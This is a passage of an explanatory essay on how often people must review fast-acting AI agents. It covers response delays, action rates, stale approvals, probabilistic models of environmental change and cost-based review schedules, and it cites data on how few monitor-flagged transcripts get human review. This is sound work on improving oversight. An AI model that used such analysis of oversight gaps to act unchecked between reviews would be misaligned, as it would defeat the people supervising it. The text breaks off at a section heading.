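# How often people must review fast-acting AI agents, and when the environment can be treated as unchanged between reviews

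## Actions, reviews and delays

An AI agent is a computer program, usually built around a language model, that pursues a task by acting on its own. At each step it might run a search, edit a file or send a message, then read the result and choose what to do next. The people responsible for an agent oversee it by reviewing what it has done or is about to do, and they can stop or correct it, but they do not review it continuously. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a study of the European Union's AI Act, lists "limited or intermittent human oversight" among the features that distinguish agents from ordinary AI tools. How much can go wrong between reviews depends on how fast the agent acts, how quickly people respond, and whether they can undo what it did.

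Suppose a company sets an agent to clean up its customer records. The agent takes one action every two seconds. An action is one operation on something outside the program itself, such as opening a record, correcting an address, merging two entries that seem to belong to the same person, or deleting an entry. A supervisor reads the agent's log every 30 minutes. The review interval, which is the time between one human review of the agent's work and the next, is therefore 30 minutes, and in that time the agent takes 900 actions that nobody has yet reviewed.

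At 9:10 the agent begins merging the records of different customers who share a name. The supervisor opens the log at 9:30, takes twelve minutes to confirm that the records are not real duplicates, and then needs another eight to reach the administrator who can withdraw the agent's access. The merging stops at 9:50. The response delay, which is the time from the harmful action until someone stops it, is therefore forty minutes. The agent performs 1,200 actions in that time, a third more than in a review interval, although many are harmless lookups.

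### Before, during or after

The supervisor in this case reads the log after the agent has acted. She could instead have required the agent to ask for approval first, or watched it as it worked. The term "review interval" means something slightly different under each arrangement.

When an action needs approval, the agent proposes it and waits. If every action needs approval, the interval between reviews shrinks to a single action and the person sets the pace. At ten seconds a proposal, the supervisor would need two and a half hours to approve what the agent gets through in thirty minutes. Agents already spend much of their time waiting for people. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites a figure from the AI company Anthropic that sessions with its model Claude consist of around 80% idle waiting for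 human input of any kind, not only approvals.

So companies tend to ask for approval only where an action looks sensitive. The review interval then runs from one request to the next, and nobody sees the actions that the rules allow in between. In July 2026, OpenAI described this design as common but said it works less well for agents that run for hours or days, because checks on single actions no longer track the intent of the agent's trajectory, the whole sequence of its actions on a task. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research on agents, similarly write that a series of calls can each be allowed and still add up to an outcome that nobody would have allowed. For example, merging two records under the name of Maria Schmidt looks reasonable, and forty such merges in a row would look odd only to someone who saw them together.

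Monitoring the agent while it runs removes the waiting. If a person monitors it, the interval is the time between two glances at the screen, which shouldn't be counted as zero just because the screen is on. Zhu and Cai note that an operator who sees every call may miss the one that matters among hundreds. More often, a second program monitors the agent and alerts a person when something looks wrong. A signal then sets the interval instead of the clock, which makes this an event-triggered review.

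It is easy to count the program's check as the review, and I think most claims about "continuous monitoring" invite that mistake.

 

Human review does not begin until someone opens an alert. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people read about 50 of them, after automated filtering and summarising. A company in that position can truthfully report near-complete monitoring even though nearly all of its agents never get another human review.

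Review afterwards is the loosest of these arrangements. The agent works and someone reads the record later, so the interval is the time between reading sessions. Such a review can prevent only the mistakes that would have followed the one it finds. Pistillo and colleagues also quote Anthropic as saying that its human reviews almost always take place within a week of the transcript. An agent that acts every two seconds, as in the invented case, takes 302,400 actions in a week if it runs without a break.

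### What the response delay is made of

In the invented case, twenty of the forty minutes passed before the next review. The supervisor then spent twelve minutes judging the mistake, and she and the administrator spent eight acting on her decision. Reviewing more often shortens only the wait before the review.

The effect shows up in the averages. If a mistake is equally likely to begin at any moment, and the supervisor notices it the first time she looks (a kind assumption), the wait averages half the review interval:

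| Review every | Average wait | Judging and acting | Average response delay | Actions in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 min | 15 min | 20 min | 35 min | 1,050 |
| 10 min | 5 min | 20 min | 25 min | 750 |
| 5 min | 2.5 min | 20 min | 22.5 min | 675 |
| 1 min | 0.5 min | 20 min | 20.5 min | 615 |

Reviewing thirty times as often cuts the number of actions by about two fifths, but no review schedule can bring it below 600. Giving the supervisor her own stop button, so that she can act in ten seconds instead of eight minutes, would prevent 235 actions per mistake. Halving the review interval from 30 minutes to 15 would prevent 225 and require twice as much reviewing.

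Real delays can be even more lopsided. Pistillo and colleagues divide the delay at slightly different points: from the agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to the start of a person's review, and from the start of the review to the remedy. They illustrate it with an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. The monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and the run ended two and a half hours after that. Detection and the wait for a reviewer took at most 18 of the roughly 168 minutes, so a perfect monitor and an immediately available reviewer would have removed only about a tenth of the delay. This is one incident, and nothing suggests that it is typical, but it shows that faster detection can leave most of the delay in place.

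Intervention does not have to wait for human judgment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how control over AI could fail, lists the steps as detect, understand, decide and intervene, but notes that they can overlap. For example, an automatic limit or a precautionary shutdown can act on a warning before anyone understands the problem. OpenAI has adopted a similar rule for its model Astra. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (September 2026), the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and a run stops if staff cannot clear the flag in that time. Slow judgment therefore interrupts the run, whereas under the usual order it would give the agent more time to act. Some harmless runs stop too, and the 30 minutes is a target rather than a measured result.

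### Action rate

The action rate is the number of actions that an agent, or a group of agents, takes per unit of time. The record-cleaning agent's rate is 30 actions a minute. Multiplying the rate by the response delay gives the number of actions the agent or group takes before anyone stops it. The last column of the table was calculated this way.

It also links review intervals measured in actions to those measured in time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems in 26 domains, in which 68% ran at most ten steps before intervention. How long that interval lasts depends on how long each step takes. Ten steps take the record-cleaning agent twenty seconds, but they would take an hour and forty minutes for an agent whose every step is a ten-minute experiment.

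Neither steps nor clock time is the right unit for every purpose. The harm an agent can do tends to grow with the number of its actions, so a limit of ten steps between reviews restricts that harm however fast the agent acts. But customers move house, colleagues edit files and prices change as time passes, regardless of how many steps the agent has taken since the last review.

The action rates of agents in a group add up, so ten record-cleaning agents take 9,000 actions in half an hour. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure of approximately 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work there at any one time in August 2026. If each took only one action a minute (an assumption, for scale), together they would take 900,000 actions in half an hour. A group can also lengthen the response delay, because its alerts go to the same few reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues consider a surge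 of 5,000 flags against a capacity of about 50 reviews a week, which would take a hundred weeks to clear. They concede that reviewers could speed up in an emergency, and surely they would, but they would have to work a hundred times faster to finish within a week.

A model's published "time horizon" does not measure how long an agent can safely run unattended. It is the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a person would need. Zhu and Cai warn that this human time is a proxy for the task's difficulty. A 50% success rate is also well below what many uses demand.

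### What people can undo

Twelve hundred unseen actions may be a nuisance or a disaster, depending on how hard they are to undo. An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state fully and easily, as with an edit to a file whose previous versions the system keeps. It is hard to reverse if restoring that state is possible but takes substantial money, work or time. It is irreversible if no later action can restore that state, as when an agent discloses a confidential address to a stranger. Zhu and Cai observe that software often allows a return to a saved snapshot, while physical work generally has no equivalent.

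The type of review must fit the type of action. Reading a log afterwards is adequate for reversible edits, but people can control an irreversible step only if the agent requests approval before acting. Zhu and Cai describe a request made after the agent has acted as "notification rather than control".

An action can move from one of these categories to another if it is repeated many times or if the response is delayed. Undoing one wrong merge might take two minutes, which is negligible, but undoing 300 takes ten hours. A wrong merge is also simple to undo at 9:11, but if the billing system uses the records at 9:40 and sends one customer's invoice to another, undoing the merge no longer undoes the harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the general point that once other systems have taken up the effects of an action, stopping the source may prevent further damage but leave the earlier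 consequences in place. A long response delay therefore lets mistakes accumulate and makes the early ones harder to repair.

### Wiener's warning

The worry that people may lose control of a machine simply because they are slow is much older than language models. The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960). He argued that even a machine no cleverer than its makers can finish its task before they understand how it did so. Although they remain free in theory to criticise what it does, their criticism may come long after it could make a difference.

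Wiener's examples fit the parts of the response delay fairly well. An example of waiting is the owner of an automated bottle factory who goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock because he learns six months late that he should have stopped production. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop. Wiener remarks that if the boy had needed to search his master's library for the counter-spell, he might have drowned before he found it. That delay would have been in acting, since he already knew what was wrong. A driver who sees the wall and hits it anyway has too little time to both judge and act.

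Wiener also insisted that the power to stop a machine is of little use without information. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he gets no feedback from them about his position. Similarly, an operator with a working switch may not know when to use it until it is too late.

Wiener had little evidence for this. The learning machines he could cite played checkers well enough to beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of training, and the rest of his support was fable and analogy. The structure of his argument has held up better than his examples. He described the dangerous case as action "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene" before it is complete. Both conditions matter, because people can repair fast work if it is revocable and interrupt irrevocable work if it is slow.

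When both conditions hold, Wiener advised making quite sure beforehand that the purpose put into the machine is the one we really want. He did not propose a schedule of inspections. Periodic review is an attempt to manage with less certainty by letting the machine run for a while, then checking and correcting it. Anyone designing such a scheme must work out how long the gap between reviews can be and what must stay true during it.

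## What it means for the environment to be unchanged

If a supervisor approves an agent's plan at 9:00 and the agent is still working from that approval at 9:30, she is relying on the static-environment assumption, which is that whatever her review was based on stays true until the next one. People seldom state this assumption, but Lilienthal and Hong (2025) do in *Mind the Gap*, a study of security flaws in agents. They write that an agent normally proceeds as though its environment stayed the same from one action to the next, and that existing defences for agents also assume a stable state between actions.

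*A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (2025) treats this as a yes-or-no question of whether the environment can change between an agent's observation and the action based on it. In a working company it nearly always can, so the answer doesn't help much in deciding whether to trust an approval. It is more useful to ask which changes would leave the approval valid.

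### Four versions of the assumption

Suppose the company with the untidy customer records now wants to delete the dormant ones. The agent lists 4,000 customers who have ordered nothing for three years, and at 9:00 the supervisor approves the deletion. She relies on four facts: the listed customers are still dormant, none of them owes money, last night's backup is complete, and no court has ordered the company to keep the records. Her colleagues keep taking orders and editing records all morning. This case, its numbers, and the rates in the calculations below are illustrative.

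Under the strongest version of the assumption, *no change*, the database at 9:30 is exactly what it was at 9:00. This fails as soon as a colleague corrects a phone number or the agent makes its first approved deletion. It can hold only where someone enforces it and the agent does nothing but read or think. Many tests of agents that operate a computer through its screen enforce it by freezing the screen while the agent decides. *One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) shows how much this can inflate an agent's success rate. One agent succeeded 96% of the time when a correct response stayed valid until the agent acted, but 29% when the task continued in the meantime, although it received the same screen images on the same schedule in both cases.

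*No relevant change* is a weaker requirement. Every fact the approval relied on must still hold, but anything else may change. The corrected phone number no longer matters, but an order from a listed customer does. Applying this version requires knowing what the approval relied on, which supervisors don't usually write down. *NAQD Env* (2026), a benchmark in which a model must withdraw prepared actions when events undercut them, suggests that such a record should include conditions that must hold, such as the complete backup, and impediments that must be absent, such as the court order. It should also show which facts depend on which, since a derived fact can't be relied on once its source fails. "Dormant" is a derived fact here, so if someone finds that last year's online orders never reached the order table, part of the customer list is wrong even though nobody has edited it.

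Permission is only one of the facts on the list, and checking it alone is an easy mistake. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes "authorization decay", in which a call that was valid as a task's first step may be invalid as its fiftieth even though the agent's credentials have not expired. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) separates two conditions for such a call: nobody has withdrawn the permission, and nobody has revised the data it was based on. Software that enforces only the first condition will pass every test in which a user cancels an approval, but it will fail every test in which the data changes after approval, because it accepts a stale approval, meaning a permission still in force after the facts that justified it have changed.

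A system can check whether anything relevant has changed since an approval by comparing version numbers. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme in which an approval can include the version numbers of what it depends on. The system rejects the action if a required number has changed, whether a second or a week has passed. This check is strict because a version number shows that something changed, but not how much. If the approval used a single number for the whole list of 4,000 customers, one new order would block the entire clean-up.

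A supervisor might reasonably accept a few changed records. *Bounded change* allows relied-on facts to change as long as the total change stays below a stated limit, such as 20 of the 4,000 customers becoming active again. *Bounded loss* limits the cost of acting on outdated facts, for example to €500, where restoring a wrongly deleted record from the backup usually costs €10.

| Between 9:00 and 9:30 | No change | No relevant change | Bounded change | Bounded loss |
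|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague corrects an unlisted customer's phone number | fails | holds | holds | holds |
| 3 listed customers place orders | fails | fails | holds | holds (€30) |
| 30 listed customers place orders | fails | fails | fails | holds (€300) |
| 1 listed clinic places an urgent order, which the deletion cancels at a cost of €5,000 | fails | fails | holds | fails |

The last two rows can't be neatly ranked. If no relevant fact has changed, both limits hold trivially, but a small change guarantees a small loss only if someone has shown that no single record is worth much. Computer scientists often assume that loss depends on the size of the change. *Online Learning for Active Cache Synchronization* (2020), for example, describes a search engine whose loss from serving an outdated page depends on how far its copy differs from the original. That may be reasonable for web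 pages, but for customer records it would miss the clinic. The company ultimately cares about bounded loss, which is also the hardest version to establish because it requires knowing how much loss each possible change would cause.

### Static, stationary and familiar

An environment is stationary if its rules of change stay the same, even if its state keeps changing. The company's order desk takes about eight orders an hour this week, as it did last week and last spring. Nobody knows who will order next, but the pattern is steady, so the company can count past orders and estimate how fast its lists go out of date. A reviewer can use that rate in calculations, but a particular approval can still become invalid when the state changes.

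Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, report measurements that fit this distinction. They took actions proposed in five simulated systems that adjust their own settings, and checked whether the verdict on each action, admissible or not, would have been the same some steps later. In a simulated sensor network, the verdict differed in nearly half of the cases after both one step and eight. A state that fluctuates quickly within an unchanging pattern would produce such a flat curve, though Shraga and colleagues caution that the curve alone doesn't identify the cause. In a simulated online marketplace, the share of verdicts that differed rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight. In a job-dispatching system, it was 5.3% after eight. An eight-step-old approval may therefore be nearly worthless or nearly as reliable as a new one, depending on the system.

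Neither idea covers a shift in the kinds of input the agent meets, which machine-learning researchers call distribution shift. Suppose the company buys a competitor and loads its customer records overnight, with the family name first. Nobody edits anything for the rest of the day, so the environment is completely static. But the agent handles the new format badly and starts merging the records of people it would have kept separate the day before. Everything the supervisor checked about the database still holds, but her evidence that the agent is good at the job no longer applies, because it came from a different kind of record. She could add "the records look like the ones I tested it on" to her list of relied-on facts, and "no relevant change" would then cover this case too, but nobody can check that fact by looking at a version number.

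### When slow change can count as none

Most people who treat an agent's environment as unchanged between reviews are probably relying on something like timescale separation, in which one process is so much slower than another that it can be treated as fixed while the faster one runs. They know that the customer list changes, but think it changes too slowly to matter in half an hour. A driver planning a trip across town similarly treats the streets as fixed and the traffic lights as changing, although road crews alter the streets every year.

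We can quantify "too slowly to matter." In *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, Cho and Garcia-Molina calculated how often a search engine's copy of a web page is current if the engine revisits the page at regular intervals. If the page changes at random moments, then on average the copy is current for a fraction (1 − e^−r)/r of the time, where r is the rate at which the page changes divided by the rate at which the engine revisits it. The copy is current 99.5% of the time with a hundred visits per change (r = 0.01), 95% with ten, and 63% with one. The two rates are well separated by most standards in the first case and equal in the last.

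When an approval relies on many facts, the ratio has to be calculated for all of them together, because facts that each change rarely can change often as a group. Suppose that an approval relies on a list of 4,000 dormant customers, that each comes back on average once in eight years, and that the company is open 2,000 hours a year. A single customer then changes once every 16,000 working hours. With a half-hour review interval, the ratio for that customer is 1 to 32,000, so their entry is practically static between reviews. But the 4,000 customers together come back 500 times a year, or once every four working hours. The ratio for the whole list is therefore 1 to 8, which is too high to treat the list as unchanged.

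A fast agent can also narrow the gap between its own speed and the environment's, because its actions change the environment. An environment that changed slowly before the agent started may change faster while the agent runs.

### Steady drift

Some of the facts an approval relies on are quantities that change gradually. Suppose the agent saves a copy of each customer's scanned contracts before deleting the record, and the supervisor has checked that the backup disk has 120 GB more free space than the clean-up needs. If colleagues fill the disk at no more than 40 GB an hour, the approval stays valid for at least 120/40 = 3 hours. In general, if a quantity changes by at most v per hour and the approval allows for a change of up to e, the approval stays valid for at least e/v hours.

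Shraga and colleagues make the same argument but measure time in steps. If a measured quantity changes by at most b in each step, it changes by at most K × b in K steps, and an approval remains valid as long as this total is no more than the initial margin. Their simulated sensor network was allowed to lose up to 10% of its data packets. If it were losing 6% now and the loss could rise by at most one percentage point per step, an approval that relied on the limit would remain valid for four steps.

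The calculated interval is guaranteed only if v is a maximum. If colleagues have averaged 10 GB an hour all month, dividing by 10 gives twelve hours, but one large video upload can use up the whole margin in minutes. Shraga and colleagues had no known maximum for their systems, so they used a running average of recent changes and call the result an estimate, not a safety guarantee. The agent's own contribution also belongs in v. If it writes 20 GB an hour of unplanned temporary files, total drift rises to 60 GB an hour and the interval falls from three hours to two.

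The time also runs from the observation, not the approval. If the supervisor read the disk figure at 8:20 and approved at 9:00, she has already used forty minutes of the three hours. An agent also uses up this time while it thinks. In one of Chen and Wang's tests, an agent has to click a moving balloon, whose size is the tolerance and whose speed is the drift. The agent clicks where it last saw the balloon, but by the time the click arrives, the balloon has moved and the click misses by 84 pixels.

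### Changes at random

A drift bound doesn't help with facts that change all at once. A dormant customer, for example, stops being dormant the moment she places an order, with no gradual change beforehand to monitor. For such facts, reviewers can at best have a probability that nothing has changed since the last review.

Let L be the average number of changes per hour to the facts that the approval relied on. To find the chance that all these facts still hold t hours after the review, we can divide that time into very short slices. In each slice, the chance that one of the facts changes is L times the length of the slice. The facts must stay unchanged in every slice, so we multiply the chances of no change in each one. As the slices get shorter, the product approaches exp(−Lt), the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power −Lt. Cho and Garcia-Molina derive the same expression for the chance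 that a copy of a web page is still current.

L has two parts, outside change and agent-made change. Outside change comes from other people, programs and events. *AgentAbstain* (2026) gives the examples of another party canceling a reservation and another process locking a file. According to *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), long tasks raise the chance that the environment changes between planning and execution. Agent-made change comes from the agent under review. The approved deletions don't count, since the supervisor expected them. But suppose the agent also merges duplicates, and one merge moves a recent order into a record on the deletion list. That customer is now active, so the agent has undermined the approval it is working from. Chen and Wang describe a smaller example, in which an agent's earlier click changes the screen while the agent is still choosing its next action.

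If u is the rate of outside changes, a the agent's action rate, and q the chance that one action alters a relied-on fact, then

L = u + a × q.

For the 4,000 dormant customers, u is 0.25 changes an hour. With no agent running, the chance that all the facts still hold after half an hour is exp(−0.25 × 0.5), or 88%. If the agent takes 600 actions an hour, each with a 0.1% chance of altering a relied-on fact, it adds 0.6 changes an hour. That is more than twice the rate from everyone else in the company, and it lowers the chance to 65%. The last row of the table uses the faster pace of the record-cleaning agent described earlier, one action every two seconds.

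| Actions per hour | Outside changes per hour | Agent-made changes per hour | All facts hold after 30 min | Chance falls to 50% after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 88% | 2 h 46 min |
| 600 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 65% | 49 min |
| 1,800 | 0.25 | 1.8 | 36% | 20 min |

When an approval lasts for a set number of hours, a faster agent makes it go out of date sooner, even in a company where little else changes. If the supervisor instead approves a fixed job of 300 actions, the agent itself causes the same amount of change at any speed, and a faster agent leaves less time for outside changes. At 600 actions an hour, the job takes thirty minutes, and there is a 65% probability that all the facts behind the approval still hold at the end. At 1,800 actions an hour, it takes ten minutes and the probability is 71%.

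These percentages are the chances that no relevant fact changes, which is a strict standard. The supervisor may accept a few changes. At 600 actions an hour, the chance that at most one relied-on fact changes in half an hour is 93%, and the chance that at most two do is 99%. Here, allowing up to two changes instead of none raises the probability more than stopping the agent altogether would. A changed fact is also not in itself a harm. If the agent deletes a listed customer's record at 9:05 and she places an order at 9:20, her order does not make the deletion wrong at the time it happened, although she will still need her record back.

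### What the formula presupposes

Using exp(−Lt) means assuming that changes follow a Poisson process, in which they arrive independently of one another and at a constant rate. The chance of a change in the next minute is then the same whether the last change happened a minute or a month ago. *Age of Information With Non-Poisson Updates in Cache-Updating Networks* (2023) notes that the exponential is the only distribution with this property, so if the chance varies with the time since the last change, the formula is wrong and not just imprecise.

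Cho and Garcia-Molina tested the assumption by downloading about 720,000 pages from 270 popular websites every day for four months in 1999. Among pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes closely followed the exponential curve. They acknowledged that daily visits could not show whether a page had changed more than once in a day, and that some pages may change on a fixed schedule.

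Li, Cline and Loguinov, in *On Sample-Path Staleness in Lazy Data Replication*, had a more basic objection. Pooling many pages can produce an exponential curve even if no single page follows one. They took one source with a complete history, Wikipedia's article on George W. Bush, which people had edited 44,296 times in ten years. The edits came in bursts, the lengths of successive gaps were correlated, and the rate rose and fell with the time of day. To keep a copy of the article outdated no more than 20% of the time, Li and colleagues report, the Poisson models call for 95 downloads a day, when 8 are enough. (The Poisson formula they quote, together with the article's average gap of 1.86 hours, gives about 28 and not 95. It is still more than three times too many.)

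The exponential formula was too pessimistic here because edits come in bursts with long quiet stretches between them. It gives a 76% chance of no edit in the half hour after an approval given at a random time, while the curve that Li and colleagues fitted to the gaps between edits implies about 84%. For an approval given just after an edit, however, the fitted curve implies about 55%. This lower figure may be the relevant one, because people tend to ask for approval when someone has just finished working on something.

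Adding u and a × q always gives the right average rate of change, but the merged changes may not have the simple timing of the separate streams. *Age of Information in Gossip Networks* (2023), a survey, cites a proof that if two streams each have independent gaps between changes that follow a single distribution, the merged stream does too only if both are Poisson. If colleagues edit in bursts after meetings while the agent works at an even pace, L is still the right average number of changes per hour, but exp(−Lt) is no longer the chance of no changes in time t.

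Someone then has to estimate the rates. *Modeling Updates of Scholarly Webpages Using Archived Data* (2020) divides the number of changes seen by the time spent watching, and warns that the rate is roughly constant only over short periods. This method may be good enough for u, since the company has its order history. The agent's q is harder to estimate. If a reviewer examines 1,000 actions and finds none that altered a relied-on fact, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, by a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of actions examined, at 95% confidence). With that rate and 600 actions an hour, the half-hour figure would be 36% instead of 65%. Published records of agents are little help in estimating q. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examines 95 failed runs, and in 92 of them no action touched a shared or outside system. *AgentAbstain* leaves changes from outside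 the agent to future work.

The same study gives a reason to doubt that q stays constant during a run. It cites results for the coding agent SWE-agent, running on the older model GPT-4. The agent's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Hard tasks may explain part of the difference, since they cause both the first failure and the later ones. Still, if failures tend to follow failures, the formula underestimates both the chance of a long clean run and the risk in a run that has already gone wrong.

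### Other agents in the same environment

From the supervisor's point of view, a second agent's actions are outside change, so the simplest estimate adds them to u. If ten agents work on the same customer records, each taking 600 actions an hour, and each action has a 0.1% chance of altering a fact that her approval relied on, L rises to 6.25 changes an hour. The chance that all the facts hold for half an hour is then 4%. The true chance may be lower, because this estimate assumes that the agents act independently.

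Agents that share an environment react to one another's changes. When one agent's correction shows up in another's next search, the second agent changes something in response, which leads to further changes. If all ten run on the same model with similar instructions, they are also likely to pick the same records and "fix" them in the same way at about the same time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* lists stale reads, conflicting writes and unclear ownership among the usual results of dividing work between agents. An agent may also find files and messages left by agents that have stopped.

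Two approvals that are each correct when given can also cause an error together. Suppose a company has two records for Maria Schmidt. One supervisor checks that the second record exists and lets an agent delete the first. Another supervisor checks that the first exists and lets a different agent delete the second. If both agents act before either checks again, the company has no record of her. A rate such as 0.1% per action can't be used to estimate this risk, because the approvals themselves make the conflict likely.

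Approvals that rely on the same source also become outdated together. Li and colleagues make this point about copies of a web page, which all become outdated at once when the source is updated, so keeping more copies adds less protection than it seems to. If ten supervisors have each approved a job based on the same order table, one correction to that table can make all ten approvals outdated at once.

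## Calculating how often to review

How often a supervisor should review depends on how fast her approvals go out of date and how much time each review takes from other work. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, weighed these two factors in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (1970). In his model, a supervisor watches a process that varies by itself, such as a factory's demand for steam, and resets the controls after each look according to his best guess.

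*Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control* (Moray, 1980) describes how the supervisor's knowledge goes out of date in this model. Right after a look, he knows the demand. For a while he can still guess it well, since demand seldom moves far in a few minutes. Eventually the old reading stops helping, and his best guess is the long-run average, which he knew before he looked. Looking less often lowers the hourly cost but leaves him working from older readings. Sheridan's rule is to choose the interval that maximizes what the information is worth minus what it costs, per hour. The supervisor has to calculate that worth before he looks, by averaging over everything he might see.

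As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a supervisor who always sets the boiler for average demand wastes $100 of fuel an hour. A fresh reading saves all of it at first, but the saving fades exponentially, to $61 an hour after one hour and $37 after two, so a single reading can never save more than $200 in total. The best interval between readings is 64 minutes if each costs $20, and about 3 hours 20 minutes if each costs $100. If a reading costs $200 or more, he should never take one, however badly the boiler runs, because it would cost more than it saved.

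### How people actually sample

Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, compared people with the optimal strategy. Participants predicted a randomly fluctuating signal, smoothed so that its recent values gave some indication of its next ones. They worked at their own pace and chose how long to rely on each prediction before looking at the signal again. Their score combined the average penalty for looking with the squared difference between the signal and the value they had set. Participants tended to avoid long intervals between looks, even when long intervals were optimal.

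Sheridan and Rouse also used each person's choices to infer the kind of signal for which those choices would have been closest to optimal. Someone who looks too often may be behaving sensibly for a signal that moves faster than the real one. Moray attributes the shortfall to people using too little of the available information when they predict. If so, frequent looks may have partly compensated for getting less out of each one. *Costly information sampling* (2019), a study of a pointing task, found a similar excess. People adjusted correctly when the price of information changed, but almost all of them still bought more than was optimal.

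These results are no reason for confidence when the agent is fairly reliable, because participants in the experiments learned something from every look, whereas a reviewer may read fifty logs in a row and find nothing wrong. Moray warns that people may come to treat very rare events as impossible and stop checking for them, since they never find anything when they look. This is a prediction from learning theory, and he calls for research on it. Still, it is a good reason to calculate a schedule beforehand instead of letting reviewers judge when to look.

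### The simplest cost model

Someone running a boiler must constantly readjust it, but someone reviewing an agent mostly waits for something to go wrong. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) adapts Sheridan's wider framework for supervision to coding agents. It notes that these agents also have more freedom over how to do a task than the automated systems Sheridan had in mind, which largely carried out goals or instructions that people had specified.

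A simple model of the reviewer's problem needs four quantities. Each review costs c, so reviewing every T hours costs c/T an hour. Problems start at random, p of them per hour on average, and each does harm at a rate of h per hour until someone stops it. As before, a problem waits half the interval, T/2, on average for the next review, and judging and acting add a fixed delay d. Each problem therefore costs h(T/2 + d), and the whole arrangement costs

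c/T + ph(T/2 + d) per hour.

Lengthening T slightly lowers the cost of reviewing at a rate of c/T² and raises the expected harm at a rate of ph/2. The total is lowest where these rates are equal, which gives

T = √(2c/(ph)).

The delay d has dropped out, since reviewing more often doesn't shorten it.

Suppose a review costs $50, a problem starts once in a hundred hours (p = 0.01), and the problem does $1,000 of harm an hour (h = $1,000). Then ph is $10, and the best interval is √(100/10), or about 3.2 hours.

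| Review every | Cost of reviews per hour | Harm per hour while problems wait for review | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 h | $50 | $5 | $55 |
| 3.2 h | $16 | $16 | $32 |
| 8 h | $6 | $40 | $46 |
| 24 h | $2 | $120 | $122 |

A delay of twenty minutes after the review adds about $3 to each total. At the best interval, the company spends as much on reviewing as it loses while problems wait for a review. Reviewing twice or half as often as this interval implies raises the total by only a quarter. Since T depends on the square root of p, misjudging p by a factor of four also raises the total by at most a quarter.

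*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) traces the formula's logic to Duncan's 1956 work on factory inspection and applies it to an AI agent that conducts live job interviews. The agent's reliability drifts gradually rather than breaking at a particular moment. The variance of the company's error in estimating that reliability grows by q a week, and each unit of variance costs κ a week. When drift matters more than the noise in each evaluation, the best interval is √(2c/(κq)). Drift and a sudden break lead to the same square-root formula because in both cases the expected loss per unit of time grows in proportion to the time since the last review.

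Zhang and Esposito estimate from 2,611 scored interviews that after about five weeks without evaluation, the uncertainty about the agent is as large as the biggest change they saw from any software release. They call this figure imprecise because a few sudden steps account for much of the estimated drift. The best interval is a different figure, which depends on the costs of evaluation and unreliability. They also prove that evaluation is worth nothing if its findings cannot change any repair. In the simpler model, a reviewer who could see the wrong merges but not stop them would gain nothing by spending the $50.

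### What happens when the agent speeds up

If the same agent works ten times faster, it starts ten times as many problems per hour, and each does harm ten times as fast. The product ph rises a hundredfold, to $1,000, and the best interval falls to a tenth, about 19 minutes. A reviewer who needs half an hour per review could no longer keep up, because she would have to do 95 minutes of reviewing every hour.

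The delay after the review also becomes more important. A twenty-minute delay used to cost about $3 an hour. It now costs $333, more than the reviews ($158) and the harm done while waiting for them ($158) combined. Cutting the delay to five minutes would save $250 an hour, more than any change to the review schedule could save.

Speed sometimes increases only one of the two quantities. If the problem is a broken web shop that loses $1,000 of orders an hour, a faster agent breaks the shop more often, but the shop still loses $1,000 for each hour it stays broken. Only p rises tenfold, so the best interval falls to one hour.

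When p and h both rise with the agent's speed, the best number of actions between reviews stays the same. An agent that takes 1,800 actions an hour takes about 5,700 in 3.2 hours. If it becomes ten times faster, it takes that many in 19 minutes. A company can therefore schedule reviews after a fixed number of actions instead of recalculating the interval whenever the agent gets faster, but it will still need reviewers for the more frequent reviews.

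In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) also count in steps. They first watched eight people supervise agents that booked travel or edited images. After noticing a wrong result, people usually looked through the steps from the beginning until they found the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid everything from there. In the resulting model, an error spoils every step after it. The algorithm works backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints that minimise the user's expected time.

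A rough calculation shows why the answer resembles the square-root rule. Suppose that confirming a result takes 30 seconds, examining or redoing one step takes 10 seconds, and the agent errs on 5% of steps. With n steps between checks, the user examines the steps up to the error and waits while the agent redoes the rest, so each error takes about 10n seconds to correct, wherever it occurred. The average time per step spent on checking and correction is about 30/n + 0.05 × 10n seconds, which is lowest near eight steps.

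Zhou and colleagues tested their schedules with 48 people and simulated agents. Intermediate checks reduced task time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. No participant tried equally spaced checks, so the test doesn't show whether the model's checkpoints are better than those. The model also requires a clear difference between right and wrong results, which a hotel booking often lacks. In the earlier study, participants couldn't always say whether a more expensive hotel with better transport was a mistake.

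### Reviews that miss the problem

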